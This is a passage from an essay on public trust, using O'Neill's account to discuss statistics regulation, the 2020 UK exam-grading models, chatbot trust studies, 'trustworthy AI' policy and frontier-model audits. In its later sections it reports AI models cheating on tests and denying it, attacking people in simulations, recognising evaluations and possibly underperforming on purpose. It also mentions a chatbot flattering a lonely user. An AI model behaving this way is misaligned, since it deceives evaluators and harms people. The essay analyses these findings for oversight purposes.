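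This extension of O'Neill's idea is helpful but loose. A shop that promises refunds loses money when its goods are bad. When a program's forecasts are bad, only the people who sell or use it can be penalised, and they also decide whether to publish its forecasting record. Calibration can therefore show something like competence in a program, but questions of honesty still apply to the people behind it.

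### The regulator's three pillars

Hand notes that the UK's code of practice for statistics separates people from methods. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which maintains the code, organises it under three pillars. Trustworthiness concerns the people and organisations that produce statistics, quality concerns their data and methods, and value concerns whether the statistics are useful to society. In the OSR blog post *The Code Pillars*, a member of staff explains that the first pillar is called "trustworthiness" rather than "trust" because of O'Neill. An organisation can demonstrate trustworthiness by repeatedly showing that it is honest, reliable and competent.

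The trustworthiness pillar is narrower than O'Neill's concept, because much of what she would call competence comes under quality. This separation is useful in practice because dishonesty and bad estimates can occur independently and need different remedies. But a reader who knows only that an organisation is "trustworthy" in the regulator's sense doesn't know whether to believe its numbers.

The blog post also says that people will come to trust those who are reliable in these ways, whereas O'Neill thinks that an institution can become trustworthy and still not be trusted.

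The third edition of the code, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025), divides the pillars into ten principles. The accompanying standards turn some of O'Neill's concerns into routine procedures. Producers must announce release dates in advance and normally publish at 9.30am, which makes it harder for a minister to delay bad figures until a convenient day. They must also keep ministers' statements out of the release and explain how uncertain their estimates are.

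The edition also introduces standards for how public bodies use figures in speeches, press releases, social media posts and official publications. These apply to ministers and special advisers as well as statisticians. If a minister quotes an unpublished figure, the department should publish it as soon as possible, ideally that day. The OSR bases the standards on "intelligent transparency", its version of O'Neill's intelligent openness. Spiegelhalter welcomes the standards in his blog, especially the instruction to prevent misunderstandings before they spread, and suggests adding "don't be dull" to the next edition. The current edition mentions artificial intelligence only briefly, as a development that may magnify older threats such as misinformation.

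### The 2020 exam grades

By then the regulator had dealt with a much more public dispute over algorithms. When the pandemic closed schools in March 2020, the governments of England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland cancelled the summer exams and told their qualification regulators to find another way of awarding grades. All four regulators used statistical models, which differed in detail but combined teachers' predicted grades, rankings of the students in each subject, and past results of the students themselves or of earlier students at their school.

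The results came out in August and caused widespread dissatisfaction. Newspapers reported talk of a "mutant algorithm", according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Securing public confidence in algorithms* (2021). All four countries dropped the calculated grades and reissued results based on what schools had originally submitted. The Royal Statistical Society then asked the OSR to investigate.

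The resulting review, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), found that all the teams acted with honesty and integrity. They were trying to give students the most accurate grades they could, with little time and limited data. They consulted the public and made explanatory videos. They also checked whether the models widened existing gaps between groups of students, and the models did not.

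However, the review concluded that they had not fully communicated the models' limitations or the uncertainty of the results. They didn't publish the full method until results day, partly because they were still developing it, partly to avoid worrying students, and partly because they feared that schools would adjust the grades they submitted. This last reason is a real difficulty for openness, since publishing a formula early can corrupt the data that go into it. But the delay meant that few outside statisticians could find problems while there was time to fix them.

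Most of the checks were on averages. Hardly anyone reviewed individual results before release, because the regulators expected appeals to correct mistakes. Yet a model that relies on a school's history can be unfair to an unusual student. The best mathematician a school has had in years might receive a lower grade because nobody there had recently done as well. The press looked for students whose grades were far below their teachers' predictions, and the OSR thought these concerns were predictable. Many people also believed that the models had penalised poorer students, and the finding that gaps had not widened overall did little to change their minds.

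Spiegelhalter's distinction between claims made about an algorithm and claims made by it helps to explain the failure, though the review doesn't use it. The qualification regulators had reasonable evidence for some claims about their models, such as that gaps between groups would stay about the same. But a student had very little evidence for the model's claim that she deserved a C in chemistry. No one had been able to try the system out before it affected people's lives, either.

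The OSR asked why the models had failed to command public confidence, whereas O'Neill would ask whether they had deserved it. If the models couldn't reliably give each student the right grade, then students who refused to believe their results may have been placing their trust well. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes publication of OSR review* partly supports this reading, since it attributes the withdrawal of the models to "significant inconsistencies" in the results. The OSR deliberately avoided a verdict on how well each qualification regulator had performed, so its review can't settle whether the models deserved confidence. The review also doesn't show that the teachers' grades were more accurate. When the education secretary promised in January 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", he was responding to what the public would accept, which may differ from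 what is accurate.

The Office for Statistics Regulation applied the lessons in its *Guidance for Models*, which is for anyone building a model for public decisions, from a simple regression to machine learning. The guidance tells teams to ask first whether they need a model. They should then name a senior person who answers for its output, show the method to outside experts and test it on the groups it will affect.

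In the guidance, the OSR also asks for more explanation where more is at stake. For a model that gives households advice on saving energy, it may be enough to change the inputs many times and check that the output responds sensibly. If a health score will determine which services a patient can get, the people affected should be able to learn how the model reached its result. The OSR adds that technical checks can show that a model is fit for purpose without making anyone trust it, a position closer to O'Neill's than the optimism of the blog post.

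### What makes people trust a chatbot

Most people who use a chatbot never see an evaluation of it and judge it by the conversation. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested which features of the conversation affect users' trust. They analysed results from 115 people, mostly young adults around the University of Southern California. Of these, 58 used chatbots that varied in warmth and competence, and 57 used chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy.

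All the chatbots ran on Google's Gemini 2.0, a model that Google has since superseded. The researchers instructed it to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, one of the same three levels of competence, which gave nine combinations. Each participant talked to every combination twice, about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated each combination on seven-point scales.

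Competence affected trust far more than warmth did. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by about 2.3 points, an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.72. Most of that gain, about 2.0 points, came between minimal and medium competence. Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised trust by about 0.6 points, and trust didn't differ significantly between medium and maximal warmth. Trust didn't depend on whether the topic was factual or personal.

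This is fairly good news for anyone who wants trust to follow trustworthiness, because participants marked down a chatbot that seemed incompetent. But a company can still gain 0.6 points by changing the chatbot's tone. Warmth also raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's *competence* by about 0.4 points, so a friendly manner seems to have affected the judgement that ought to guide their trust. Warmth may be relevant evidence in a friend, as philosophers who connect trust with goodwill might say, but a few lines of instructions produced the chatbot's warmth.

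The larger effect also needs some caution, because participants rated how competent the chatbot seemed, and the experiment did not measure whether their trust matched the accuracy of its answers. It also did not vary honesty. Someone who doesn't know the subject might trust a chatbot that gives wrong answers fluently about as much as one that gives right answers. To tell them apart, users would need a record of how often each chatbot had been right on such questions, but the participants had only the conversation to judge by.

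## The dispute over "trustworthy AI"

Most users can't check whether a chatbot is as trustworthy as its manner suggests, so somebody else has to set standards for the system and check that it meets them. The European Commission made an early attempt at this in June 2018, when it set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The guidelines came out in April 2019 and made "trustworthy AI" a standard phrase in policy. The group used the phrase for AI that is lawful, ethical and technically robust, and listed seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability.

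According to Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020), the group's guidelines aim to let people trust not only the technology but also the designers and organisations behind it and the wider arrangements in which people use it. For a hospital that buys a program to read scans, that would mean trust in the program, in the company and the hospital's managers, and in the routine by which a radiologist checks the results.

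The AI HLEG, as the group is known, also hoped that trust would help AI to spread, and wrote in a December 2018 draft that an ethical approach "will generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI". In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019), European Commission officials argued that guidelines would also hold developers in every member state to the same ethical standards.

O'Neill would probably have few objections to the requirements, since the group wanted developers to deserve trust before they got it. But she rejects the aim of increasing trust, which changes what counts as success. Suppose half the patients at one hospital refuse a sound program, while patients at another accept a program that misses tumours. Judged by uptake, only the first hospital has a problem. On O'Neill's view, the first should give its patients better evidence and the second should stop using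 its program.

The House of Lords discussed trust in AI in much the same terms on 10 February 2025. The Bishop of Oxford cited a government survey in which 43 per cent of the public trusted that AI's impact would be positive and 33 per cent believed it would be negative. He asked what ministers would do to improve trust as they brought AI into institutions such as the National Health Service. Lord Vallance replied for the government that trust was key, and that the government was committed to high standards of data protection for this reason. He mentioned AI that reads scans, reduces missed appointments and helps with pathology. *Bishop of Oxford asks about improving public trust in artificial intelligence* (Church in Parliament, 2025) reproduces the exchange.

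The survey has the same weakness as polls about whole professions, and can't help a patient decide whether to trust any of these programs. Data protection keeps the patient's scans private but doesn't make the program better at reading them. A reply based on O'Neill's argument would have said how often each program is wrong and who checked.

### The case for saying "reliable" instead

Ryan thinks nobody can trust AI, however well it performs. He compares three philosophical accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means predicting that they will do what you need, and their motives don't matter. On the affective account, which Baier and Karen Jones developed, you also expect them to act out of goodwill towards you. On the normative account, you expect them to do it because they ought to, and you can blame them if they don't.

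AI can meet the conditions all three accounts share. People can have confidence in a self-driving car, it may drive competently, and its passengers are vulnerable if it crashes. But Ryan argues that AI can't have goodwill, because it feels nothing and nothing matters to it, and that nobody can sensibly hold it responsible. That leaves the rational account, which he says describes mere reliance. The difference shows in how we react to failure, since we feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret but only disappointed when a lift breaks down. Ryan borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears the law. They can rely on him to treat them well, but they never trusted him, so he couldn't betray them.

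Hatherley (2020) comes to the same conclusion in *Limits of trust in medical AI*. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. By contrast, a patient with a chronic illness trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. Hatherley thinks our relation to a medical program is more like the burglar's, because the program has no motives, and if it makes a fatal mistake we blame the designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. He would call the EU's project "reliable AI", and notes that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, had also suggested that AI is the wrong sort of thing to trust.

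Hatherley also worries that once programs diagnose better than doctors, doctors will have to defer to them, and patients will end up relying on a machine instead of trusting a person. This conclusion seems hasty, because a doctor who follows a program's advice still has to decide whether her patient resembles the people its developers tested it on. She is responsible for that decision, and the patient can trust her to make it well.

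The new name would also have a drawback, because "reliable" doesn't obviously cover fairness or privacy, both of which the EU group asked for. A recruitment program that always rejects older applicants, for example, is very reliable in one sense.

Ryan cites O'Neill in support of his position, but her work supports it only partly. In passages he quotes, she does separate reliability from trust. She says that competent people with the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but needn't agree on whether to trust them, because trust often goes beyond the evidence or falls short of it. Ryan also counts her among the philosophers who think the trusted person must act from a commitment to the other party. But her later list of conditions leaves out motives, so the argument that AI lacks goodwill rests much more on Baier than on O'Neill.

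Part of Ryan's argument is also out of date. He limited it to AI built for specific tasks, and described any emotional reactions such AI might display as programmed in advance. That doesn't fit today's chatbots, whose developers train them rather than write their answers. Whether a trained model could have something like a motive is a more open question than it seemed in 2020, though nobody has shown that a model cares about its users.

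### Defending the word

Some philosophers defend a looser sense of trust. Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Ryan discusses, accepts that machines don't meet the usual criteria, but says people can have "virtual trust" or "quasi trust" in them because machines appear to us as something like other people. This seems right as a description, and it may explain why people trusted the warmer chatbots more in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment. Ryan answers that such trust is always misplaced and helps companies obscure their responsibility. O'Neill's question applies either way, because a person who trusts a chatbot only in this loose sense can still be right or wrong to take its advice about a mortgage.

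Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion argue that an AI system can be trustworthy without goodwill, to the extent that it meets obligations that come from its function. They answered critics in *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators* (2025). The function of a smoke alarm is to detect smoke, so it ought to go off in a fire, and if it stays silent we can say that it failed to do what it ought without blaming it. This answers Hatherley's point about obligations, provided one accepts that a thing can have an obligation without being open to blame. But somebody has to decide what the function is. If a company builds a chatbot to keep people talking, a chatbot that flatters a lonely user for hours fulfils its function very well, yet the user would still be unwise to take its advice.

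Simion has also used norms to explain when people may trust without evidence. In *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) argue that we are entitled by default to trust someone to do something if a norm in force requires it and we have no reason for doubt. Most of us trust bus drivers this way. O'Neill is less willing to allow trust without evidence, though she too accepts that trust can begin with very little. If we extended the default to AI, the exception for doubt would matter a great deal, because by 2026 researchers had found several reasons to doubt AI systems.

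The simplest reply is that people should trust the designers and operators. Ryan himself accepts this. Someone who buys through eBay relies on the website to work, he says, but trusts the company to protect them from fraud. The philosopher Matthias objects that nobody has enough control over a learning system to be responsible for everything it does. Ryan replies that carmakers would probably be glad to blame the software for a crash, and would then take less care to make it safe.

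This reply fits O'Neill's writing best, since in her work on digital communication she tries to identify the people and companies behind a message. But we still have to judge the machine, because an honest and careful company can sell a program that works badly.

### Competence, honesty and reliability in a model and its developer

O'Neill did not apply her three conditions to AI models, so applying them to models is an inference from her account. The competence condition applies almost unchanged, since testers can give a model the task in question, in stages like Spiegelhalter's if the stakes are high. It makes sense to ask "To do what?" about a model, as it does about a fishmonger, because a model that translates contracts well may not notice an unfair clause in one.

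Reliability, in the everyday sense, also applies to AI. Testers can ask a model the same question in fifty different wordings and count how often the answer is right. They have to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model, as with any updated algorithm.

Honesty is harder, because it isn't clear that a model believes what it says or means what it promises. Researchers can set that problem aside and check whether a model's account of its own conduct matches what it did. The results so far are poor. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, gave five leading models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the same institute, describes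 a related gap in a model made by the American company Anthropic. In simulations the model frequently attacked people even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would do real harm.

These mismatches are a good reason to doubt a model's reports about itself, whether or not they amount to lies. A perfect match would be weaker evidence of honesty in a model than in a person, because something like a fuel gauge can be accurate without being honest.

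All three conditions apply to the developer much as O'Neill meant them, because a company consists of people who have beliefs and make promises. Competence would include knowing how to test a model and keep it under control. An honest developer would publish bad results along with good ones, and a reliable one would do so for every release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the AI testing group Apollo Research, gives a further reason to look at the company, which is that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. One example is whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

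Outsiders have patchy evidence about this. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without testing by the institute (AISI), the first time it had bypassed AISI. The public therefore can't count on an AISI test for every new model, though this doesn't show that the model was unsafe or that the company broke a promise.

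When outsiders review a company's work, the company may set the terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation group METR, worked only from Anthropic's own report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. They disclosed this, and said that Anthropic had redacted nothing, that its comments had changed none of their conclusions, and that they expected different terms in future. Their disclosure helps readers assess the review. However, a veto could mean that the public sees only the more favourable reviews, and outsiders can't tell how many were blocked.

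### Tests that a model may recognise

AISI's tests have the advantage that the developer doesn't run them, but the model may notice that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs in one test before release.

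This only slightly weakens evidence of competence. A model that solves a problem in a test can solve it, whether or not it recognises the test, though a low score is less conclusive because a model might fail on purpose. Evidence about conduct is weakened more. A teacher who sees an inspector at the back of the room may give a better lesson than usual. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a model capable of deception could likewise look harmless in tests it recognised and behave differently in use.

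Excluding runs in which a model considered whether it was being tested could greatly weaken the evidence that it behaves well. Suppose a model completes 100 runs without misbehaving. If every run counts, the result is reassuring, because a model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of such a record. If we exclude the 96 runs in which the model considered whether it was being tested, only four remain, and even a model that misbehaved half the time would have about a 6 per cent chance of completing four runs without misbehaving.

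That second assumption is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider whether it is being tested and then act exactly as it would have anyway. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, separates noticing a test from acting differently because of it. Anthropic did look for a connection between the two, and its reviewing system judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers know that the test results need correcting but not by how much.

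AISI's figure therefore makes good behaviour in that test weaker evidence, but it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves badly in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. AISI has also built a tool that makes its tests more like ordinary use, which should help as long as models can't distinguish the two.

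### What audits will add

A law that Illinois passed in July 2026 should give the public better evidence about developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first US law to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI. The audits apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law.

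Several of the rules address problems O'Neill raised about auditors. The auditor must know the subject, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must sign the report and state the method and any conflicts of interest, and the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final law, also requires the auditor to explain any serious departure from the rules and recommend improvements. This is closer to O'Neill's intelligent accountability than a target or a score would be.

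A good audit could show the public whether a company does what it said it would do, which is evidence of reliability and some evidence of honesty. The engrossed bill also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. According to Morrison Foerster, penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for any company that must be audited, so the fine alone is a weak reason to believe what a company says.

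Such an audit won't show whether the framework is good. The law lists the subjects a framework must address, including the point at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but each company decides where that point lies, so a company that promised little and kept its word could pass. The company also picks the auditor and may not rehire a strict one. Readers will see only the redacted report, with a description of what the company removed and why. Under the engrossed bill, they couldn't get the full report from the state through a freedom-of-information request.

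The audits also leave out most of what people want from a chatbot. They concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A clean audit in 2028 would be a reason to trust a developer to follow its own rules on such dangers, but not a reason to believe what its chatbot tells a patient about her stomach pain.
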